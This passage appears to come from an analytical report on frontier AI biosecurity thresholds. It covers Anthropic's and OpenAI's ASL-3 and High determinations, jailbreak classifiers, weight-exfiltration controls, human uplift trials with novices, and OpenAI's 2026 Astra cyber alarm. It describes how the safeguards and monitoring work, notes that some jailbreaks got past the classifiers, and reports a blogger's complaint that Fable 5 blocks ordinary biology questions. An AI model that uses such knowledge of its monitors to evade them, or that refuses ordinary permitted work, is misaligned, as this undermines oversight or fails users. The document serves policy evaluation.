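The test results alone gave mixed evidence that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It passed the 80 per cent mark on one virology task, where the score is the best of five attempts, and scored in the middle zone on the other. It beat the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic regarded that test as saturated. On the knowledge questions it did slightly worse than its predecessor, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. The measured uplift of 2.53 was just under the acceptable limit of 2.8, but the trial had too few participants to distinguish the two figures.

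Anthropic also relied on the judgement of biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte, who questioned the models for three days. They found that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the path to a weapon, but it still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers reported that its behaviour was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before.

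Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It said it had not determined whether the model had passed the CBRN-3 threshold. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2. Some later accounts blur the difference between taking this precaution and finding that the model had passed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues, for example, list the threshold as "declared crossed" for Claude Opus 4, though they add that the declaration was provisional and precautionary.

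### The safeguards that followed

ASL-3 covers both the public's use of the model and the security of its files. For public use, Anthropic concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. Anthropic assumed that an attacker would need help over a long period and many conversations. It did not design the new measures to block single facts that are already easy to find, because these would add little.

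The main barrier is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read Claude Opus 4's inputs and outputs and stop harmful answers as the model produces them. Anthropic first described which uses it prohibits, which are acceptable but close to prohibited ones, and which are plainly harmless, then generated artificial examples of each and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

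Anthropic also uses slower monitoring systems to find attacks that the classifiers missed. It pays outsiders who report jailbreaks and works with firms that watch public forums and black markets for them. When it learns of a new jailbreak, it generates many variations and retrains a classifier on them, which it expects to take days or weeks. Approved organisations with legitimate work in the field can get exemptions.

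Outsiders have a harder time judging how well this works. Anthropic reports that the system blocked every harmful answer when testers repeated simple harmful requests about biology with the new safeguards on. People who set out to defeat the classifiers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it has effective remedies. The classifiers also block some legitimate questions from biologists.

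The security half protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole them could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit works because the files are so large. If they took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabits a second, copying them would take over nine days, and staff would have that long to notice.

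These controls target criminals, terrorists and other attackers without a state's resources. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with lasting access to the weights. Until then, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the threats behind CBRN-3 did not call for protection against either group. That may be right, but the company loosened the standard shortly before the first launch that had to meet it.

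### OpenAI's forecast, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI forecast in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its upcoming models would reach the High threshold in biology. Its reasoning model o3 was still below that threshold. OpenAI wrote that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough. To find problems with its new safeguards, it had already added early versions of them to o3 and other current models.

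OpenAI's safeguards broadly resemble Anthropic's. Monitors check for suspicious biological activity in every product that uses a frontier model and block unsafe answers. A blocked answer triggers an automated review, and a person looks at it if necessary. OpenAI can suspend the user's account and, in extreme cases, tell the police. It paired biologists with people skilled at defeating safeguards to look for weaknesses, since few testers know both subjects.

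OpenAI places more weight than Anthropic on how the model answers. For legitimate but sensitive subjects such as virology, it trains models to give the public a general explanation, but not step-by-step instructions or help with failed experiments. The general explanation is meant to be useful to experts but not to novices, because the High threshold concerns novices. The approach also restricts legitimate virology students, who are novices too. OpenAI planned to give vetted institutions fuller access.

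In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. GPT-5 followed in August. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High threshold but treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI had taken the same position on ChatGPT agent. It applied the High safeguards to both without claiming to have shown that a novice could build a weapon with either model's help.

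OpenAI's own procedure, the April framework, does not list this option of treating a model as over the threshold while leaving open whether it has crossed. Under the framework, automated tests come first, each with an "indicative threshold" that the company sets beforehand. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. The framework lists three steps the group can take: find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, such as a wet-lab study. The closest provision has the company start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross the threshold.

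### The burden of proof

By contrast, Anthropic's policy had required this precaution since October 2024. The company must make the case that a model is far enough below a threshold, or else act as though the model has crossed it. According to a footnote, there may be a "substantial period" in which a model is not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

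Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score on a test is at least 60, and testers estimate that score at 52, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 42 to 62. Because the interval includes scores above and below 60, the test neither proves the model dangerous nor rules danger out. A developer who requires proof of danger before strengthening safeguards would do nothing, while one who strengthens them unless danger is ruled out would act.

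With an interval that wide, the second developer acts on any estimate of 50 or more, so the test's uncertainty serves as a safety buffer. Anthropic had dropped its explicit sixfold buffer in the 2024 revision of its policy because the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

The rule also gives developers a reason to make their tests more precise. If safeguards were required only after a model was proven dangerous, a vague test would suit the developer, since it never proves anything. Under this rule, the developer must keep extra safeguards in place until tests show that the model is safe, which a vague test can't do. A developer who could narrow the interval in the example to between 49 and 55 could release the model with ordinary protections.

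Acting early also has practical advantages. Anthropic found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine which side it is on. A company that waited for the answer would have to either hold back the model for months or release it unprotected. The precaution can also be reversed, unlike dangerous help that a model has already given. Anthropic said that it might return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests cleared it. Most importantly, companies need practice with safeguards, and it is better to discover faults in them on a model that is probably not dangerous.

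These arguments do not apply to open-weight models, because users can train the safeguards away. A developer who cannot rule out that such a model is dangerous has no equivalent of ASL-3 to rely on, and the only real precaution is not to publish the weights.

### Room to decide either way

The "cannot rule out" standard works as a rule only if someone has specified how much doubt is too much. In the invented example, an 80 per cent confidence interval would run from about 45.5 to 58.5, entirely below the danger mark, so the developer could clear the model at 80 per cent confidence but not at 95 per cent. Anthropic's policy calls for "strong evidence" and a "compelling case" but gives no probability for either, and OpenAI's determinations reflect "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

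Claude Sonnet 4 scored above 50 per cent on both virology tasks. Anthropic would rule danger out only below that mark, and scores in this range called for further evaluation. Anthropic nevertheless treated the model as safely below CBRN-3 and stressed that it had scored under 80 per cent on these tasks, the mark for ruling danger in. That was the wrong mark to cite, because Anthropic's policy puts the burden on proving safety. The uplift trial had used an earlier version of the model that was probably weaker. Anthropic planned more tests but did not expect them to change its decision.

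The decision may well have been correct, because the uplift was much lower than for Claude Opus 4 and Deloitte's specialists found the model similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7. But an outsider with only the scores and the policy could not have predicted that one model would get ASL-3 protections and the other would not.

The definition of CBRN-3 also leaves room for judgement. The main text of Anthropic's policy describes a model that significantly helps people to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. In the appendix with the full definition, help in obtaining, producing *or* deploying them is enough. Claude Opus 4 helped considerably with some parts of the path to a weapon and poorly with other key parts, so one could reasonably argue that it had crossed the threshold under the appendix's wording but not under the main text's. Anthropic keeps a more specific list of the abilities that worry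 it, but shares that list only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

Anterola and colleagues see a wider danger in thresholds that outsiders cannot check. A company can release its models as fast and as widely as it likes while claiming to keep commitments similar to its competitors', which puts pressure on those competitors to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI also reserved the right to lower their safeguards if another developer released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to say so publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

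All of these tests may measure the wrong thing. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, raised that question about Claude Opus 4 within weeks of its release. Anthropic was unsure how uplift in a written exercise translates to the real world, and the experts it surveyed disagreed about how much of an obstacle tacit knowledge is. Taking precautions is a sensible response to these doubts but does not remove them. Anthropic presented the protections as provisional, and according to Anterola and colleagues, it still applied the same classification to its new models in April 2026.

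Once a developer treats its models as over the lower threshold, it next needs to watch for the upper one, and preparations for that were less complete. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that in 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. The criticism is half right. By May 2025 Anthropic had defined the dangerous ability, CBRN-4, but not the safeguards it would require. It had openly withdrawn the promise to define tests for each level in advance, and promised instead to specify the safeguards before it trained or released a model that reached the threshold.

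Anthropic did rule out CBRN-4 for Claude Opus 4. Specialists thought the model was unlikely to give experts substantial help with novel weapons, and it could not reliably complete a set of computer-based biological design tasks. The third piece of evidence, a set of questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, was much weaker. Anthropic had no passing mark for these questions, so it checked only whether Opus 4 did much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 scored 45 per cent and Sonnet 3.7 scored 41, while SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10. Anthropic warned that comparing each model with the last could hide a gradual rise past an important threshold, and it did not count the result as strong evidence.

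## 2025 and 2026: controlled trials of people working with models

The precautions of 2025 did not show how much a model like Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 helps a person. Only a controlled trial with people can measure that directly, and few developers run one. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. The other six included OpenAI, which had run a 100-person trial of GPT-4 about 18 months earlier.

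Three trials published in 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, novices with models did no better at laboratory work than novices with the internet. In another, novices with models were more than three times as accurate as those with the internet on biology problems at a computer. In the third, Amazon asked non-experts to plan attacks with four kinds of weapon, and its model gave material help with only one.

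### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial of hands-on work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

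Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them made up a core sequence, and Active Site preregistered completion of all three as its main measure. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

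Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about 1.6 per cent, raising it to about 17 per cent, or anything in between.

The trial was this imprecise because almost everyone failed. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and the specialists and experienced forecasters it surveyed had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

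The smaller steps are more informative. Of the people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Active Site tracked. These steps are far from being 22 separate pieces of evidence, because the same people took part in all the tasks, and anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones.

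After finding that the main comparison had too little power, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that a novice with a language model would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95 per cent credible interval). The analysis deserves less trust than one registered in advance, because the researchers chose it after the fact. Still, it is reasonable evidence that the language models of mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chances at such tasks, though it does not rule out a doubling.

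Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day exercise. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports a total of three successes for the internet group but describes only two.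 Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what people could do alone.

Los Alamos advises other testers to choose a task that hardly anyone can complete without a model, since a model can't improve results much if most people already succeed. But Active Site's trial shows that if hardly anyone succeeds with a model either, even 153 participants are too few to detect uplift. Los Alamos also suggests dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, which would yield useful data from everyone, however hard the whole task is.

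### At a computer

Models helped people much more when the whole task took place on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically worked on one longer problem each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

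Models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent, which is roughly 3.4 times as high. The main result, that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a correct answer with and without models, where the odds are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Summaries have repeated the larger number as if it compared accuracies, including a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

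The gain is large by either measure. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet and 27.7 per cent with models. On the human pathogen test, the scores were 10.4 and 41.3 per cent. Novices with models beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one, though the comparison somewhat favours the novices because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models.

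Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices who used them scored 25.3 per cent. Some of these novices had tested language models before, so lack of practice only partly explains the gap. They may also have overruled correct answers that they could not check.

Models gave no measurable help on one long virology problem. People with them scored 53.4 per cent and people without them scored 58.2. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because models help most with finding the right source, and the organisers had already given every participant the key scientific paper. The organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result only weakly supports that explanation.

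In the same study, 89.6 per cent of people with models did not mention any difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. However, some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and they were answering exam questions, many of which developers may never have meant to block. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well safeguards would work against someone asking for help with an actual weapon.

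### One gain, three measures

Part of the apparent conflict between the laboratory and the computer comes from how researchers express a gain.

| Result | Without a model | With a model | Ratio of rates | Percentage points gained | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1 | 0.78 |
| Active Site, growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | 14 | 1.8 |
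| Los Alamos, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 40 | 6.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, all tests | About 5% | About 17% | 3.4 | 12 | 4.16 |

Models added about as many percentage points to success at growing cells as to accuracy on computer-based tasks. The ratios between people with and without a model are very different because 55 per cent of the laboratory comparison group grew cells without one. The ratio for that task therefore could not exceed about 1.8, even if everyone with a model succeeded.

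A ratio measures how much a model changes a person's chance of success relative to their chance without it. Estimating how many more people would succeed requires the gain in percentage points and the number of people who try. "Twice as likely" can therefore mean a tiny gain on a nearly impossible task or a large one on a moderately hard task. If testers report the success rates of both groups, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

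### Anthropic's written trials

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a trial that was quicker than a laboratory trial, which takes months. Contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They worked in groups of eight to ten people. One group used basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. Every participant made critical errors. According to Anthropic, the internet group averaged 25 per cent of the marks, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42 per cent and the Claude Opus 4 group 63 per cent. These scores produced the uplift figures of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, on which the company partly based its decisions.

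Anthropic gives margins of ±13 points each for the internet and Opus 4 groups and ±11 points for the Sonnet 4 group. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk, 2.8, is inside the Opus 4 interval and above the Sonnet 4 interval. Under these assumptions, the trial supports the decision to treat the two models differently. If the margins mean something else, the intervals could be wider.

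No model could have reached the upper mark in this trial. In its threat analysis, Anthropic placed significant additional risk at an uplift of 5, or a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which presumably means a gain of 80 percentage points. The internet group scored 25 per cent, so even if everyone with a model had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4 and the gain 75 points.

Anthropic later ran a trial on virology protocols as part of its tests for ASL-4. Published summaries give an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just under the threshold of 2 that the company had set beforehand. The 1.82 is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.53 for Opus 4 because the two trials set different tasks.

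If scores varied as much as in the earlier trial, Anthropic would need roughly 5,000 people in each group to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Under the "cannot rule out" standard that the company had applied to Opus 4, a result of 1.97 could not clear a model by itself.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 again lists a virology protocol trial, along with an uplift trial in creative biology. *RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, compares the models by the average number of critical failures in the virology trial.

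| Model | Average critical failures |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 |

By this measure, Opus 4.6 gave less help than the model it replaced. It may have been worse at this task. But if the groups were as small as in 2025, a few weaker participants could also have raised the average number of failures by one, and results this noisy would be a poor way to track gradual progress.

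Mythos Preview did best of the three, but nobody using it produced a complete protocol. More than a dozen experts who tested the model gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4. In another trial, graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In the system card *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that the next-generation Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

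### Amazon's three groups

Amazon's trial is the only one of these that covers all four CBRN domains. Gupta and colleagues report 527 usable participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. Most had taken at least one college course in the relevant field but had not completed a degree in it. The nuclear scenario had no minimum coursework requirement because it concerned smuggling, which no ordinary course teaches. Participants played a fictional attacker with a fixed budget and wrote a plan in stages.

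Gupta and colleagues wanted to know whether a model helps people more when they write a plan from scratch or when they improve one they already have. They therefore used three groups in each domain:

- The crossover group spent six hours planning without the model on the first day, then four hours revising the same plans with the model on the second.
- The control group planned without the model on the first day and did not return.
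- The treatment group planned with the model on the first day and did not return.

"Generative uplift" is the difference in scores between the treatment group's plans and all the plans written without the model. "Revisionist uplift" is the change in the crossover group's scores from the first day to the second. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. Some judged the science, and others judged practical matters such as whether the police would stop the attack.

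Nobody in the study revised a plan without the model. People usually improve their work if they get another four hours and a fresh look at it. The measured revisionist uplift includes that improvement, so it probably overstates the model's contribution.

Amazon counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and at least 10 per cent of the scale. At least one measure had to meet this standard both for writing and for revising. Three further criteria concerned the model's instructions and the reliability of the plans. The table shows the main results, including the experts' average estimate of the chance that a plan made with the model would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the material. Where the two kinds of expert disagreed, Amazon used the lower average.

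| Domain | Material uplift | Share rated expert-level (mark: 10%) | Estimated chance of delivery | Mark for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

Only the radiological domain met every criterion. Its clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans that people wrote with the model from the start. Technical experts gave those plans a 28 per cent chance of delivering the weapon, compared with 17 per cent for plans that people began alone and then revised with the model. Perhaps people with a weak first plan tried to repair it when they should have started again. In at least one domain, the effects on writing and revising were both significant but went in opposite directions, so a trial of either alone would have been misleading.

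The reliability criterion is less informative than it looks. Gupta and colleagues based the thresholds for delivery on records of past plots and thefts. The radiological threshold is 7 per cent because 3 of 42 recorded radiological plots led to the use of a weapon. The chemical threshold is 55 per cent because just over half of recorded chemical plots did. The radiological plans would have fallen short of the chemical threshold, and even of the biological one. The criterion also makes no comparison with the control group, so it cannot show that the model is why a plan looks likely to work.

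Amazon then added training examples targeting the kinds of help it had found, updated its content filters and tested the model again. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the criteria. The complete early-warning sequence of test, alarm, response and retest took place before release.

### What Amazon's rule catches and misses

The rule raises an alarm only if the effect is statistically significant, the effect is large enough, and two comparisons agree. This makes false alarms extremely rare, but each added condition makes missed alarms more likely, and those are the more harmful mistake, as OpenAI argued in 2024.

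Suppose, for example, that experts score plans from 0 to 10, so a material gain is at least 1 point. Individual scores, and individual changes from revising, have a standard deviation of 2 points. As in a typical domain of Amazon's trial, 45 people write with the model, 90 write without it and 45 revise. The tester corrects for 40 comparisons, two on each of 20 measures. After that correction, a gain in the writing comparison has to reach about 1.2 points to be statistically significant, which is more than the 1-point minimum for a material gain.

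| True gain from the model | Writing test passes | Revising test passes | Both pass | At least one passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Almost never | 0.1% |
| 0.5 points | 3% | 5% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 1 point | 31% | 50% | 16% | 66% |
| 1.5 points | 81% | 95% | 77% | 99% |

These figures are for a single measure and treat the two comparisons as independent. A model that adds exactly the amount Amazon defines as material would fail to trigger the alarm about five times in six. An improvement across many measures would be more likely to trigger it, since only one of them has to pass.

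Larger groups would reduce this problem, but a more basic one is that the rule requires a model to help both people writing a first plan and people revising one, while a real attacker needs only one of these kinds of help. If a model turned novices' first plans into excellent ones but did nothing for people who already had a plan, the rule would never find material uplift, however large the gain. Amazon's own results include a partial example from the chemical domain, where the model improved the practical side of revised plans by nearly the material amount but did not improve the science.

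An alarm that triggers when either comparison passes would be much more sensitive, as the last column shows. Across all 20 measures, it would wrongly flag a harmless model about 2 per cent of the time. The two rules would fit well with the distinction Gupta and colleagues draw between preliminary signals and confirmed findings. Passing either comparison could prompt precautions and further testing, and passing both could count as confirmation.

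The strict rule that makes it hard to raise an alarm also weakens the retest, since a model that still added a full point on one measure would usually pass. To show that the added safeguards had worked, Amazon would need to report how large a remaining gain the retest could rule out.

### Why the results differ

Chan and colleagues conclude that models have so far helped mainly with digital tasks, and they warn against directly comparing estimates from written tests, computer work and laboratories. They suggest separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

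The type of task seems to explain much of the gap between the laboratory and computer results. Model generation can't explain it, because both groups of researchers used models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. A shortage of laboratory time can't explain it either, because Active Site's participants had up to 156 hours, about twelve times the longest time allowed for any of the computer problems.

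Manual skill was not the only obstacle, however, and models did not always supply the necessary knowledge. Active Site had expected growing cells to be difficult, since people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Far more people failed at other tasks, including assembling DNA, which depends on choosing the right sequences and materials. Models often got these choices wrong, although a written exam could test the same knowledge. People who used models submitted their first orders sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the correct materials.

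This makes the laboratory result less reassuring about later models. Better written advice would help little if manual skill had been the only obstacle, but a model that gives correct advice could remove any obstacle caused by wrong advice. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, people overstate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and current models can accurately guide a user through an advanced virology procedure. However, accurate guidance does not show that a novice could carry out the work.

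Users' skill also matters, but the trials have not established how. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university training in biology to gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Active Site looked for such differences and found none, but it could check only the cell-growing task, and detecting a subgroup effect takes many more people than detecting an overall one. Heavier use of models did not predict success either. Of the people who had models, 40 per cent never uploaded an image to one, although many laboratory problems are visible.

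The trials gave participants different amounts of help with the hardest parts of an attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and its participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Amazon's and Anthropic's participants had to plan every stage but carried out none of them. No published trial measures a person's chance of completing the whole process, and none ever will, because it would require participants to try to make a weapon.

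### Results that arrive after the models have gone

OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, during Active Site's trial. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks and Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. Active Site published its results in February 2026, six months after the last session. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for the study by Zhang and colleagues, and only 11 per cent of participants used it. The Los Alamos results on o1 appeared four months after GPT-5 was released.

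In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on Active Site's trial as the main evidence about hands-on work by novices. By then, Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.8 and to its Mythos models.

The delay uses up the safety buffer. If a developer waits for a trial that takes *d* months before it starts preparing safeguards, the earlier rule for the alert mark *a* becomes

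*a* ≤ *c* − *r*(*t* + *d* + *p*).

In the earlier example, danger began at a score of 80 (*c*), scores rose 5 points a month (*r*), tests ran every six months (*t*) and preparation took two months (*p*), so the highest safe mark was 40. Active Site's trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication, not counting planning. Adding eight months lowers the mark to 0, so every model would have to trigger the alarm. Testing every two months instead of six would raise the mark only to 20.

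A developer can avoid this by taking precautions first, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and using the trial to decide whether to keep them. Anthropic's two-day written trial was short enough to run before release, but it measured plans, not laboratory work. A developer can also apply a trial's result to models that are no more capable than the one tested. In May 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond its most capable model. If such a judgement is sound, a new trial is less urgent.

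An old result cannot rule out danger from a model that is more capable than any before it, which is the case that matters most. There are also few quick tests for novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding that this model had not reached CB-2 either, points out that the decision depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

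Old trials remain useful for checking quick tests. A developer could give question sets to the models from summer 2025 that Active Site's participants used, and see which scores corresponded to real progress in the laboratory. The recorded steps would suit this better than the final success rates, because so few people reached the end. The comparison depends on developers keeping those models available after they stop selling them.

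## 2026: developers revise their thresholds

By the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were treating their leading models as over the lower thresholds in biology. In 2026 they had to judge how close new models were to the upper thresholds, and both began rewriting their policies.

### Anthropic's policy without named tests

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic therefore tests whether a model can replace expert researchers or make them meaningfully faster.

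The policy no longer names in advance the tests that decide whether a model has reached either threshold. This is reasonable in practice, because tests had saturated so quickly that any list would soon have been out of date. But it means Anthropic has committed only to a description of the danger, not to any test result that would establish it. A developer that chooses its tests after training a model may give most weight to the ones the model fails, even without intending to. The company could avoid both problems by publishing the tests and passing scores for each model shortly before testing begins.

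Version 3 also dropped the 2023 policy's pledge to pause training if a model approached a level for which Anthropic's safeguards were not ready. Anthropic may now continue if it has no significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that a pause by one company does little good if a less careful competitor overtakes it. However, the pledge had committed Anthropic to a definite response to an alarm, and the company removed it just as its models were approaching CB-2.

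### CB-1 reached, CB-2 not

Anthropic acknowledged in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that the wording of its thresholds is hard to apply. Its judgements about Claude Mythos 5, whose system card it published on 9 June 2026, illustrate the problem.

According to the article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop chemical or biological weapons, but treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution. Anthropic had taken the same kind of precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so another year of testing had not settled how much these models can help people with basic training.

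Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for earlier models, that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but it also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Both can be true if the help mostly concerns known weapons, or if the model speeds up the easier parts of a project and leaves the hardest parts to experts. But CB-2 also concerns well-resourced teams, and one thing Anthropic's testers look for is whether a model meaningfully speeds up their work. The difference between significant help and crossing CB-2 is therefore one of degree, and outsiders have no number they can use to check it.

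Anthropic released the model in two forms with different levels of safeguards, and did the same with version 5.1 on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. One judgement about inherent risk therefore covers both forms, but their residual risk differs. The safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Fable 5 handed users over to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions.

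Anthropic gave later models the same classification. It judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, with CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic thus made at least five releases in five months, although its CB-2 decisions depend heavily on tests that take a lot of experts' time.

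Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves some of that time, but any doubt about the earlier model carries over to the new one, and Mythos 5 was a doubtful case.

### Astra, an alarm in public

The fullest public record of an alarm in 2026 concerns cybersecurity, not weapons. In early August, OpenAI was testing Astra, a general-purpose model still in development. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

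| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and announced a new framework |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra met the Critical threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its full cyber capabilities limited to a small group of testers |

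OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before the first announcement, after a few days of test results and expert assessments. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Some Astra training continued under the strictest security rules, but a significant number of other tasks were still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

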